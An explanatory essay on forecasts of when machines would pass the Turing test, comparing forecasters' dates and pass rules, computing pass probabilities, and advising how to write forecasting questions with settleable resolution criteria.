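As of December 2026, machines had passed the tests in only two of the forecasts, Turing's from 1950 and Jim Gray's from 1999. Turing forecast that judges would be right 70% of the time or less, and the judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is also far above the 30% that Gray's test required.

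Most of the other forecasts are about tests that nobody has run, and some can't be settled at all. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* concerns a contest that no longer exists, and its median of July 2031 came from only five people. Barnett's Metaculus question about a two-hour test with expert judges, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), remains open.

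In the table below, "never tested" means that nobody has publicly reported a test that meets the forecast's conditions. The last column lists the other forecasts whose tests a machine would also pass if it passed this one, leaving aside luck and differences between judges.

| Forecast | Date | Its own test | A pass would also satisfy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turing, 1950 (five minutes, judges right at most 70% of the time) | about 2000 | Not met by 2000, met by 2025 | Gray |
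| Turing, 1952 ("no questions barred") | 2052 or later | Never tested | Turing 1950, Gray |
| Loebner Prize organisers, 1991 | by 2011 | Not met | Turing 1950, Gray |
| Gray, 1999 (30% of games) | after 2009, probably by 2049 | Met by 2025 | Turing 1950 |
| Kurzweil, 2002 (the wager) | by 2029 | Never tested | Turing 1950, Gray, AGI-09, Manifold |
| Kapor, 2002 (the wager) | not by 2029 | Never tested | – |
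| AGI-09 participants, 2009 (one hour) | 2040 | Never tested | Turing 1950, Gray |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (two hours, plus other abilities) | 2060 | Never tested | Turing 1950, Gray, AGI-09, Manifold |
| Metaculus, Loebner silver medal | 2031 | Cannot be settled | Turing 1950, Gray |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI (silver-type test, plus other abilities) | September 2027 | Never tested | Turing 1950, Gray |
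| Metaculus, Barnett's test | May 2029 | Never tested | Turing 1950, Gray, AGI-09, Manifold |
| Manifold, high-quality test | 2036 to 2046 | Never tested | Turing 1950, Gray, AGI-09 |
| Toews, 2024 (speech) | 2025 | Cannot be settled | – |

Passing a five-minute game meets only Gray's standard, while passing either of the detailed two-hour tests would meet nearly every forecaster's. A machine could pass Barnett's two-hour test but fail the wager's, because the wager requires it to rank at least level with two of the three human witnesses.

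### What the rules ask of a perfect imitator

Several of the rules can by chance fail a machine that judges can't tell from a person, though such a machine ought to pass any sensible test. Under the Loebner Prize's silver-medal rule, a program had to fool two of four judges. A perfect imitator fools each judge with probability one half, so it would fool at least two in 11 of the 16 equally likely outcomes, a 69% chance of the medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post from 2023, noted that a perfect bot would sometimes lose by chance. A perfect imitator that entered two contests would have a 90% chance of winning at least one.

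The computer meets the first of the wager's two conditions if at least two of the three judges call it human. Judges may call as many of the four candidates machines as they like. If each judge called a perfect imitator human 70% of the time, which is about how often judges in the two-party experiments accepted real people, it would meet this condition 78% of the time. If each judge instead had to name exactly one candidate as the machine and could only guess, each would call a perfect imitator human three times in four, and its chance of meeting the condition would be 27/32, or 84%.

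The ranking condition is harder. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the medians of two witnesses, and a rank of 4 is the most human. If the rankings are random, there are two ways for the computer to succeed:

- At least two judges put it in the top half of their rankings, so its median is 3 or 4. This happens half the time, and the computer then always passes.
- Only one judge puts it in the top half, and its median is 2. This happens 9/32 of the time, and the computer then passes only if enough witnesses tie with it or fall below it, which has a chance of 2/9. This adds 1/16.

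The total is 9/16, or 56%. It would be exactly one half if ties didn't favour the computer. If each judge calls the lowest-ranked candidate the machine, a computer that meets the ranking condition has come last with at most one judge, so it also meets the first condition. A perfect imitator's chance of passing a whole trial is then 56%.

The result of a session depends on how the committee combines its three or more trials, which the rules don't specify. With three independent trials, a perfect imitator would pass the session 92% of the time if one pass is enough, 59% if two are required, and 18% if all three are. Kurzweil can improve these odds by calling early sessions, since a pass in any session wins the bet. With two early sessions and the final one, a perfect imitator would have a 93% chance of passing at least one if each session requires two passes out of three.

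Barnett's pass rule is much more lenient, since the machine passes even if half of the judges single it out. A perfect imitator facing ten judges and five witnesses would almost never fail. With only one witness, its chance of passing would drop to 62%. Barnett's test is therefore hard because of its expert judges, and the 50% threshold adds almost no difficulty.

### Putting measured win rates through the rules

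The same arithmetic applies to real machines if the judges' verdicts are independent. A machine with GPT-4.5's 73% win rate would take the silver medal 94% of the time, and one with GPT-5's 59% would take it 81% of the time. ELIZA, with a 23% win rate, would also take the medal 23% of the time.

Because each machine in the experiments faced one person at a time, the figures below for the wager and Barnett's test rest on three further assumptions: all the human witnesses are equally convincing, the machine's odds against each one match its measured win rate, and judges treat the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine. The first row uses the University of Reading's 2014 rule.

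| Rule | Perfect imitator (50%) | GPT-4.5 (73%) | GPT-5 (59%) | ELIZA (23%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading: at least 10 of 30 judges | 98% | over 99% | over 99% | 13% |
| Loebner silver: 2 of 4 judges | 69% | 94% | 81% | 23% |
| Wager: one trial | 56% | about 90% | about 70% | about 15% |
| Barnett: ten judges, five witnesses | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | just over 50% |

ELIZA's even chance of passing under Barnett's rule is absurd, since an expert would recognise a 1960s chatbot within a few messages. The figure comes entirely from applying ordinary judges' verdicts to a rule that depends on expert judges. The silver-medal rule also separates machines poorly. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt lost nearly two-thirds of its games, yet at that rate it would win a silver medal 45% of the time.

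Others read a 30% mark into Turing's forecast, and ELIZA's results also show how low that mark is. ELIZA won 20 of its 73 five-minute games (27%) against Jones and Bergen's paid participants, so two more wins would have put it above the mark. In the two-party test from 2024, judges called ELIZA human 22% of the time and real people human 67% of the time. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right 72.5% of the time, close to Turing's figure of 70%.

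These results don't predict the outcome of a two-hour test. The judges were students and paid volunteers, the games lasted five or fifteen minutes, and messages were limited to 300 characters. Expert judges with two hours would probably get different win rates, which would change the calculations.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Beyond pass or fail* on how much better a judge could do. They point out that a judge can fail either because nothing in the machine's text distinguishes it from a person's, in which case no judge could succeed, or because the judge misses differences that are there. To separate the two, they asked people and GPT models to interpret short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding. More than 3,800 people then judged which answer was which in pairs containing one from a person and one from a machine.

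People found GPT-5's answers harder to spot than GPT-4's, even though most of the differences from human answers were still there. On a sensitivity scale where 0 means guessing, people's score for picking out the human answer fell from 1.10 to 0.27, or well under 60% correct. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typos and punctuation could still tell GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98% for GPT-4's. GPT-5 itself scored about 2 as a judge, far better than people did.

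An expert who knew which features to look for might therefore catch machines that ordinary judges can't. Zhao and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more often were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, but chatbot use made no consistent difference in Jones and Bergen's games. However, judges in the story experiment read finished answers and couldn't ask questions. A persona prompt that calls for slang and careless spelling would also hide some of these clues, since typos were one of the best signs of a human writer.

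The wording of the question also affected scores. People scored 0.77 against GPT-5 when asked to find the machine's answer, but only 0.27 when asked to find the human's, although the two tasks are logically the same. Jones and Bergen's judges had to say who was human. Barnett's question allows either wording, so an organiser could make the test easier or harder for the machine by choosing between them.

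The test's difficulty also changes over time under the same rules. Jones and Bergen argue that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that this idea could change quickly. They quote Brian Christian, who served as a human witness in a Turing test contest and wrote that the contest to watch would be the one a year after a machine first passes, when people would try to recover from the loss.

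### Why the dates differ

The dates differ because forecasters had different tests in mind, expected different things of machines, and disagreed about whether anyone would run the test and whether a capable model would be set up to imitate a person.

Turing's own forecasts show most clearly how much the date depends on the test. Within about fifteen months, he forecast 2000 for a machine fooling some judges for five minutes and 2052 or later for one succeeding with no questions barred. If he hadn't changed his mind about machines in between, the stricter test added at least fifty years to his forecast. The choice of test also explains most of the argument about whether a machine has already passed, since people who accept GPT-4.5's result and people who are waiting for 2029 mostly agree about what happened in the experiments.

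The choice of test matters less among recent forecasts. In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for weakly general AI, which includes a test of the silver-medal type, and November 2030 for general AI, which includes a two-hour test. The gap is just over three years, and general AI's additional requirement to build a model car probably accounts for part of it. Metaculus users seem to consider even the silver-medal type of test very demanding, since the median of 41 forecasters was that AGI would arrive about 1.3 years after a machine passed it. If GPT-4.5's result had counted as a pass, that forecast would have put AGI in mid-2026.

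Expectations of what machines would be able to do matter most where people answered the same question. Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on every rule of their bet and still took opposite sides. Experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had the same criteria, so the wording can't explain the 14-year gap between their median dates.

The forecasts on the wager best show doubts about whether anyone will run the test. The Metaculus question on the wager stood at 85%, while Manifold's prices for the same event were between 52% and 60%. If both crowds agreed about the machines, and Metaculus forecasters ignored every practical obstacle, Manifold's prices would imply a chance of roughly 60% to 70% that a fair test takes place with a suitable model. This is only an illustration, because Metaculus forecasters presumably gave the obstacles some weight. But Manifold's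 smaller market pays out on yes only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, so even a trader who was certain about the machines would have to allow for the chance that the foundation never does.

The history of the Loebner questions shows that these doubts are reasonable. One question became impossible to settle when the contest ended, and nobody has publicly reported a contest in the silver-medal format since. A forecaster could therefore have been entirely right about language models without any contest result to confirm it.

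The doubt about whether someone will have a capable model imitate a person is harder to measure, because the two crowds' forecasts for the wager combine it with the previous doubt. In the experiments, a persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Under the wager's rules, removing the persona would cut GPT-4.5's chance of passing one trial from about 90% to roughly a third.

This isn't much of an obstacle in a short test, because a persona prompt is enough. A two-hour test against experts might require training a model to keep up a character, which few people can do with the best models. Manifold traders who gave this obstacle as a reason for late dates therefore had a fair point about the wager, but it is a weak objection to the results that already exist.

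### Whether forecasters were simply wrong about language models

A simpler explanation for the late dates may be that forecasters didn't anticipate language models, and that differences between tests had little to do with it. Forecasts on questions whose wording stayed fixed can test this, because a change in definition can't explain why those forecasts moved.

This explanation holds up well for the period up to 2023. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* opened in January 2020. By 2023 its median had moved 24 years earlier, to January 2026, according to The Decoder, though some of the change came from new forecasters. But surveys by Katja Grace and her co-authors show a similar change among researchers, whose forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

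The criteria for these questions cover more than conversation, so changed views about the Turing test can't explain all of the movement. But the silver-type test was probably the hardest condition for weakly general AI, and the forecast could hardly have moved by 24 years if forecasters had still thought that test was decades away.

Since 2023, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI has moved 20 months later, although machines won far more games in 2025 and 2026 than anyone had shown they could in 2023. The median was May 2027 when Metaculus had 1,663 forecasters, June 2028 in June 2026, and September 2027 in October 2026. The median for Barnett's question may also have moved later. When Manifold set up its high-quality market, it quoted a Metaculus median of July 2028, apparently for Barnett's question, and by October 2025 the median was May 2029.

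The forecast dates got later while language models improved, more likely because nobody had organised a test than because forecasters had expected even faster progress in 2023. The conversational results were better than the sceptics expected. Underestimating the models can't explain the later dates.

The sceptics were also sometimes right about the dates. The 2023 post on the silver prize noted that Metaculus gave a 25% chance of weakly general AI by July 2024. Its writer found that hard to imagine, and it didn't happen. The post's reasoning has held up less well. From experience with "Human or Not?", the writer thought two minutes of questions from an unpractised judge would typically expose a bot, but players in that game caught bots only 60% of the time.

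The explanation also leaves out the early forecasts. Turing and the Loebner organisers expected success sooner than it came, and they weren't thinking of language models.

### How accurate each forecast was

Turing's 1950 forecast was too early by between 14 and 25 years. Taken literally, it came true in 2014, when Eugene Goostman's judges were right 67% of the time after five minutes. But that test had only 30 judges, and the program played a character chosen to excuse mistakes. Good evidence arrived only with the controlled experiments of 2024 and 2025. Turing also underestimated the storage needed, though perhaps not by much. The small Llama model that Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria tested has about a billion parameters, so at four binary digits each it takes up about four times the 10⁹ digits that Turing assumed. In their stricter test, judges facing this model were right 71% of the time,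 one game short of meeting his forecast.

The Loebner organisers were plainly wrong, since no finalist fooled a single judge in 2011, the last year of their forecast.

Gray did best of the early forecasters. As he expected, no machine could reach the 30% mark in 2009, and one has since passed it, well before 2049. But his forecast allowed a forty-year window and used a low mark.

The 2029 date can't be scored yet, but the evidence has moved in Kurzweil's favour. The questions about human experience that Kapor relied on did little to expose machines in five-minute games. Kurzweil also forecast in 1990 that disputed claims of a pass would begin in the decade after 2000. That forecast was fairly good, since the first claim to get worldwide attention came in 2014.

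The perfect-imitator calculation is a reason to think that Metaculus's 85% for Kurzweil is too high. If there is only one session and the computer needs to pass two of three trials, even a machine that judges can't tell from a person wins only 59% of the time. To reach 85%, the machine would have to seem more human than real people do, the committee would have to count a single pass, or Kurzweil would have to call extra sessions. The first is plausible, since GPT-4.5 seemed more human than its human rivals in short games. A machine that kept up GPT-5's 59% win rate for two hours would pass a session about 78% of the time. Manifold's prices allow more for bad luck, although traders' comments suggest they were worried about other things.

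The accuracy of the AGI-09 median of 2040 depends on the test length each participant had in mind. It was about 15 years too late for a five-minute test. Nobody has run the hour-long test that the researchers advised participants to imagine. The median participant gave only a 10% chance of a pass by 2020, and no machine had passed by then.

The superforecasters' date of 2060 looks much too late, and the experts' date of 2046 probably does too, but neither is strictly wrong until a machine passes a two-hour test. The 2023 Metaculus median of January 2026 was too early, because nobody had announced a qualifying system by then. The expected year on Manifold's high-quality market was 2036 in one reading and 2046 in another, so it varies too much to grade.

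Toews marked the 2025 prediction about speech as wrong. A test might well have shown the same, but nobody ran one, and the prediction did not specify a pass rule.

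## Writing resolution criteria that can settle a forecast

Nobody can grade Toews's prediction about speech because it had no rule for what counted as a pass, and the silver-medal question can't be settled because the contest closed. Better resolution criteria would have prevented both problems, although each way of tightening the wording has a drawback.

### The clairvoyant test

Decision analysts, who study how to make choices under uncertainty, test whether a question is clear by imagining that they ask a clairvoyant. The clairvoyant knows every past and future event and measurement but has no judgment. The question is clear if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. The decision analyst Ronald Howard described this test in 1988.

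"Will a machine pass the Turing test before 2030?" is too vague to settle a forecast, because even a clairvoyant would have to ask which test is meant. "Will a machine win at least 100 of 200 one-hour three-party games before 2030?" is much better, though the clairvoyant might still ask who the judges are.

A question can pass the clairvoyant test and still miss something important. *Decision Flexibility* (2013), a paper on decision analysis, points out that the clairvoyant answers only the question asked and can't mention possibilities the questioner overlooked. Someone betting on a coin flip can learn from the clairvoyant how the coin will land, but not that their opponent will have a heart attack while it is in the air. In 2019, a clairvoyant could have said that the Loebner Prize would never award a silver medal, without mentioning that this was because the contest would close.

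Forecasting tournaments apply much the same standard. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe one that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013, with more than 200 questions on subjects such as oil prices and changes of leadership. They wanted to replace predictions such as "this might happen", where "might" can mean anything from 10% to 90%. They also note two excuses forecasters use for failed predictions, that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Both excuses are easy to make about the Turing test unless the question has a deadline and a pass mark.

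The forecasting company FutureSearch has automated a similar check. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe its question-writing software in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. The software includes an AI agent that rates whether each question can be settled unambiguously. In FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, the example of a bad question is whether the robotaxi company Waymo will "expand" to London. "Expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these might come months apart.

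### Precise questions and relevant questions

Precise criteria can fail to match what people wanted to know. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to writing questions about AI, gives an example adapted from a real tournament. The question was whether an incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone, and a warship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have settled it as yes. The question's writer presumably wanted to know about military conflict.

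Metaculus's question about general AI has drifted in a similar way, since its date may depend mostly on when a robot can build a model car. Details in the criteria can also exclude results that everyone would accept. If the criteria require two-hour games and an experiment's games last an hour and fifty minutes, a literal reader has to ignore the result.

Loose criteria avoid these problems by leaving more to the judgment of whoever settles the question. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of automated betting on Kalshi, dropped one market because its resolution rule was underspecified. Anyone who bets on such a market, including Manifold's "high quality" Turing test market, is partly betting on how the operator will read the rule.

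Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this the trade-off between rigor and relevance. They recommend asking a cluster of questions, each precise enough to settle. The questions should correlate strongly with the outcome people care about but weakly with one another, so that each adds information.

Karger and colleagues also suggest a way to measure whether a question is worth asking. Forecasters estimate the chance of some later event X twice, once assuming that the answer to the question is yes and once assuming that it is no. The "evidence ratio" is the gap between the two average estimates, divided by the typical disagreement among forecasters within each case. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

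Suppose forecasters put the chance of mass unemployment by 2040 at 40% if a machine passes a two-hour Turing test by 2030, and at 30% if none does. If the standard deviation of their estimates is 20 percentage points, the ratio of the difference to the standard deviation is 10/20, or 0.5. A question about whether AI can do most office work might produce estimates of 55% if the answer is yes and 20% if it is no, for a ratio of 1.75 with the same standard deviation. The Turing test question would be much less useful for predicting unemployment, no matter how carefully someone wrote it.

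McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used a related method in *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions about AI, then estimated how much the answer to each would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction.

### How often questions fail

About 8% of Metaculus questions have been annulled, according to Bosse and colleagues. One was about when an AI program would be better than humans at making forecasts on the site. It had 185 forecasters and a median date of August 2032. Its title doesn't specify whether the program must beat a typical user, the best users or the site's combined forecast. Metaculus also has a narrower question, on whether an AI system will beat human professionals in a forecasting tournament by 2030, which forecasters gave a 98% chance. The choice of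 opponent might explain much of the difference between the two forecasts.

Failures are far rarer on the real-money market Polymarket. Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, examined 802,863 markets there and found that 0.4% ended in a 50–50 split, a void result or some other unusual settlement. Traders formally disputed 0.31% of the 529,408 markets for which dispute data were available. But more than two-fifths of all the markets were bets on whether a cryptocurrency would rise or fall in the next fifteen minutes, which is easy to check.

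The dispute rate depends heavily on where the answer comes from. It was 0.08% when an automatic price feed supplied the answer, 0.15% when a sports body did, and 1.01% when the rules gave no identifiable source. A typical Turing test question belongs to the last group because nobody publishes an official result.

Mahrous also compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. This is a reason not to fix every problem by adding another clause. But the comparison can't establish that hard wording causes disputes, because complicated subjects may lead to both hard wording and disputes.

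Software can now do some of the checking. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents draft 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents rated each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could settle it later, and only drafts with top ratings on all three passed. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the original drafts.

A human forecaster then settled 100 of these questions by hand and had to annul three. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the criteria for the other two didn't publish the required figures. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%, with a plausible range from 1.1% to 8.4%. That range includes Metaculus's 8%, so the software may not be better than human authors. Expert forecasters who rated 149 of the questions judged 8% of them ambiguous or otherwise flawed,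 although every question had passed the checks.

All of these questions had deadlines within about three months of being written. Turing test questions stay open for years, so contests have more time to end and companies have more time to retire models. A low failure rate on short questions is therefore only a rough guide to the failure rate on Turing test questions.

### Do forecasters read the fine print?

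A market is settled by its resolution criteria, and people who read only its title can easily misunderstand what they are forecasting. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) gives the example of two markets on the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport, and the two stations often record different temperatures.

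Careful readers can also misjudge how someone will apply a rule. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a Polymarket market on US forces entering Iran. Traders agreed that a US operation to rescue the crew of a fighter jet didn't count, and the price fell almost to zero, but the market then resolved as yes.

A question's rules can change after people have started trading on it. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, found 1,549 clarifications that market creators had added to the rules of Polymarket questions, usually before anyone had proposed an outcome. A clarification can prevent a dispute, but it may also change the terms under which earlier traders bought.

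There is less direct evidence about the Turing test questions. Metaculus forecasters may have given Kurzweil as much as an 85% chance of winning because they hadn't worked through the wager's pass rule, or because they expected him to get several attempts. A platform could check whether forecasters understand the criteria by giving them a short quiz before accepting their answers, as Rahimov and colleagues did with their judges.

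### Asking about a capability or an event

Barnett's question is about whether someone publishes a credible report that a machine has passed, while Manifold's high-quality market is about whether an AI exists that could pass.

Most people care more about whether a machine could pass the test than whether one has, and the answer to that question doesn't depend on anyone paying for a test. But even someone who could see the future would need judgment to say whether a machine would have passed a test that never took place. A judge has to infer the answer from other evidence, and traders have to guess what evidence the judge will accept.

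The event is much easier to check, but the forecast then includes the chance that nobody tries. *Best practices for question writing* calls this a "trivial pathway" and illustrates it with an annual contest for programs that play Angry Birds. Few people were still entering, so when a superhuman player would appear depended mostly on whether a capable team took an interest. Lack of interest may also partly explain why the researchers in the 2016 survey were wrong about this game.

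A question writer can separate the two parts by asking, "Will anyone hold a test that meets these conditions before 2030?" and "If so, will a machine pass?" The writer annuls the second question if nobody holds a test. If forecasters answer 65% and 85%, the chance of a pass is 0.65 × 0.85, or about 55%. Of the remaining 45 percentage points, 35 come from the chance that nobody holds a test.

The answer to the second question can still mislead, because people are more likely to hold a test when they expect a particular result. Kurzweil, for instance, has good reason to wait for a machine he thinks will win. Karger and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with forecasts about government policies, and they suggest asking what would happen if the policy began immediately. For the Turing test, the equivalent question would be "If the test took place tomorrow, would the best current model pass?"

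Nobody can settle a forecast about a Turing test unless the test takes place, so Karger and colleagues propose an alternative. Two teams of accurate forecasters each predict the other's median answer, and the organisers score them on how close they come. This gives both teams feedback within days and a reason to think carefully. But the teams could agree because they share a mistake, which a real experiment might correct but a third of a million dollars in prizes would not.

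### Outside contests and fallback clauses

An outside contest supplies rules, judges and a public result, so the question's author doesn't have to, but the contest can change its rules or close. Two Metaculus questions used the same Loebner standard with different wording. One was about the medal itself, and Metaculus closed it as ambiguous. The other, on weakly general AI, requires a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so it remained usable after the contest ended.

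A fallback clause does this more explicitly by stating what happens if the first source disappears. But the substitute may be easier or harder than the original, which would change the forecast's meaning partway through. The phrase "of the type" also leaves the administrators to decide how similar a test has to be.

Mahrous found that markets whose rules mentioned any special case, such as a postponement or an unavailable source, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. Among those markets, the ones that covered more special cases had much lower odds. Mahrous suggests that people add these clauses when they expect trouble, which seems right. An author who foresees one problem should probably look for others.

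### Length, judges, prompts and the pass mark

Every setting that Turing left open involves a choice between a more demanding test and one that somebody will actually run.

Two-hour games are closer to what Kurzweil and Kapor had in mind, and they give judges time to find inconsistencies. But they cost more, and researchers have so far preferred games of five to fifteen minutes.

A pass is more convincing when the judges are experts, but people can disagree about who counts as an expert. Criteria can instead require that judges complete a fixed amount of training, with practice games and feedback. This is easier to verify, but it may produce weaker judges than people who study language models for a living.

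In a two-party test, the result depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of hidden participants who are human. If 90% are human, a judge who calls everyone human is right 90% of the time. The criteria should therefore fix this proportion and report verdicts on humans and machines separately. A three-party test avoids the problem because every game has one hidden human and one machine.

The criteria should allow any prompt, including a persona, so that the test shows what the machine can do. GPT-4.5's win rate was 73% with a persona and 36% without one, so a test that banned personas would mostly measure whether the developer had trained the model to sound like a person by default. The organisers should still fix the prompt before the first game and rule out characters who can barely speak the judge's language.

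**Pass mark.** If the pass mark is a 50% win rate, a perfect imitator would fail about 47% of 200-game trials by chance. Lowering the mark to 45% reduces that to about 7%. A machine with a true win rate of 40% would then pass about 9% of the time, which is a reasonable balance.

The author should also choose settings that leave the answer uncertain. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of asking when machines can do 100% of jobs, which a few odd jobs could delay by decades compared with asking about 99.999%. For the Turing test, a five-minute game with ordinary judges is now too easy to be interesting, and requiring the machine to make no mistakes in a thousand games would be too hard.

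### Several definitions for one group

If the same forecasters give dates for a five-minute test, a one-hour test and a two-hour test with experts, the gaps between their dates show how much the definition affects their forecasts. Comparing Metaculus with Manifold can't show this, because different people use the two sites.

Asking one group about both an easier and a harder test also exposes inconsistent forecasts. If passing the harder test guarantees passing the easier one, anyone who gives the harder test a better chance by the same date is being inconsistent. In Grace's surveys, different groups answered the questions about tasks and occupations, so no respondent had a chance to notice the inconsistency.

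The disadvantage is that people may space out their answers just because they see several versions side by side. Someone who would have said 2029 for either test alone might say 2028 and 2032 when asked about both. An organiser could measure this by giving some forecasters all the questions and others only one.

### Who decides

No set of criteria covers every case, so someone has to rule on the rest. A committee does this for the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, and administrators do it for Metaculus. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) explains that on Polymarket, anyone can challenge a proposed outcome for a limited time, and holders of a digital token called UMA vote on disputes.

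Naming a small panel in advance lets forecasters look up its members' views, but it also makes the forecast partly about those views. Members may also die, quit or lose interest before a long-running question resolves. A large vote doesn't depend on any one person, but voters may know little about the subject and could have money on the result.

AI systems can do some of this work, though their errors may be biased in one direction. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 deciding when they disagreed. The combined system was wrong on 4 of the 100 questions a person checked. The Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

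Instructions can push an automated judge the other way. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding information, uses a prompt that instructs the model to declare a question unresolvable if the criteria are unclear, the sources conflict, or the evidence is indirect or doesn't match the criteria exactly. A model following these instructions would reject most claims that a machine has passed the Turing test. That is safer than settling the question wrongly, but it would leave many vague questions unanswered.

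### A weak question, rewritten

Here is an invented example of a typical weak question: "Will an AI pass the Turing test by 2030? Resolves as yes if credible media report that an AI can fool human judges in a rigorous conversation." The table covers it phrase by phrase.

| Weak wording | Problem | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "by 2030" | Could mean the start or the end of 2030 | "before 1 January 2030, UTC" |
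| "an AI" | Someone might help the machine or change it between games | "one AI system, with any training and any prompt, which nobody helps or alters after the first game" |
| "credible media report" | The reports about Eugene Goostman would have counted | "the organisers publish their rules before the first game, and the results and all transcripts before the deadline" |
| "can fool" | No percentage, and no human for comparison | "wins at least 45% of 200 three-party games" |
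| "human judges" | They could be careless or easily fooled | "judges are adults with one hour of practice at spotting chatbots, who earn a bonus for each correct verdict and judge at most five games" |
| "a rigorous conversation" | Leaves the standard to whoever settles the question | "each game lasts 60 minutes, with no limits on what judges may ask" |

The question also needs four additional rules:

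- The human witnesses are fluent adults who earn a bonus when the judge identifies them correctly, and the machine must also pose as a fluent adult.
- The judges play 50 more games, mixed in with the others, against a simple chatbot such as ELIZA. If it wins more than 15, the test doesn't count.
- If nobody has published a qualifying test by 1 July 2029, the question's sponsor pays for one, using a model that the panel chooses. If no test takes place, the question is annulled.
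- A panel of three people, named when the question opens, decides by majority whether small departures from the rules matter.

The games against ELIZA check that judges are trying. If judges guessed at random, ELIZA would exceed the limit of 15 wins in 50 games over 99% of the time. If its true win rate were 20%, it would stay within the limit about 97% of the time.

The test needs 250 games and at least 50 judges, which means 250 hours for the witnesses and 300 for the judges, including their practice. At $25 an hour, it would cost $13,750 before bonuses and supervision, less than the $20,000 stake in the Kurzweil–Kapor wager. Setting the money aside at the start would remove most of the doubt about whether anyone will run the test.

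A machine could still pass by chance under the rewritten question. If ten organisers each tested a machine with a true win rate of 40%, there would be a roughly 60% chance that at least one would report a pass. Requiring a second successful test would reduce this problem but double the cost. The question also doesn't cover two-hour tests with real experts, so people who care about Kurzweil's test would need a separate question.

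### Dropping imitation

A forecasting question can be better written and still ask about the wrong thing. In "The next Turing tests", published in *Science* in August 2026, José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and five other researchers argued that researchers should stop measuring AI by its resemblance to people. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from CHIA, the Cambridge centre where one of them works, they think the focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussions of AGI, although researchers gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago.

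They propose three other standpoints. "Diversity" concerns whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. "Partnership" concerns whether working with it helps people or makes them lose skills. "Systemicity" concerns whether its use benefits society as a whole. These questions matter more to most people than whether a chatbot can pass as human. But the standpoints are much harder to turn into a forecasting question, since people will still disagree afterward about what benefits society. A forecaster would have to choose something narrower, such as test scores among students who use a tutoring program for a year.

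In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" that keeps the judge from the original test but changes the task. The judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. A machine or a skilled professional does the work using a computer with internet access and ordinary office software, and the machine passes if it does the work as well as the skilled person. Ng criticised the original test because contests such as the Loebner Prize rewarded simulated typing errors, perhaps more than intelligence.

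This removes the need to deceive anyone, so it wouldn't matter if companies won't let their best models pretend to be human. It also fits the definition of AGI that several Manifold traders wanted. But "as well as" is no more precise than "fool". A forecasting question would have to state how many jobs the machine must try, how to choose the professionals, and whether a machine that handles calls faster but annoys more customers has done as well. Several days of a skilled person's time would also cost much more than an hour of chat.

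Ng deliberately kept Turing's judge, who can ask anything. Most AI benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, so developers end up adjusting their models to them, at least indirectly. Such a judge is harder to prepare for. This is the best argument for keeping some kind of Turing test, and it applies equally to tests of whether a machine can do a job.

Letting judges ask anything doesn't prevent every kind of preparation. GPT-4.5's persona prompt could work without anticipating the judges' questions, because many judges made small talk and decided by style. Open-ended tests are hard to game only when judges use that freedom, which is a reason to train them and pay them for correct verdicts.
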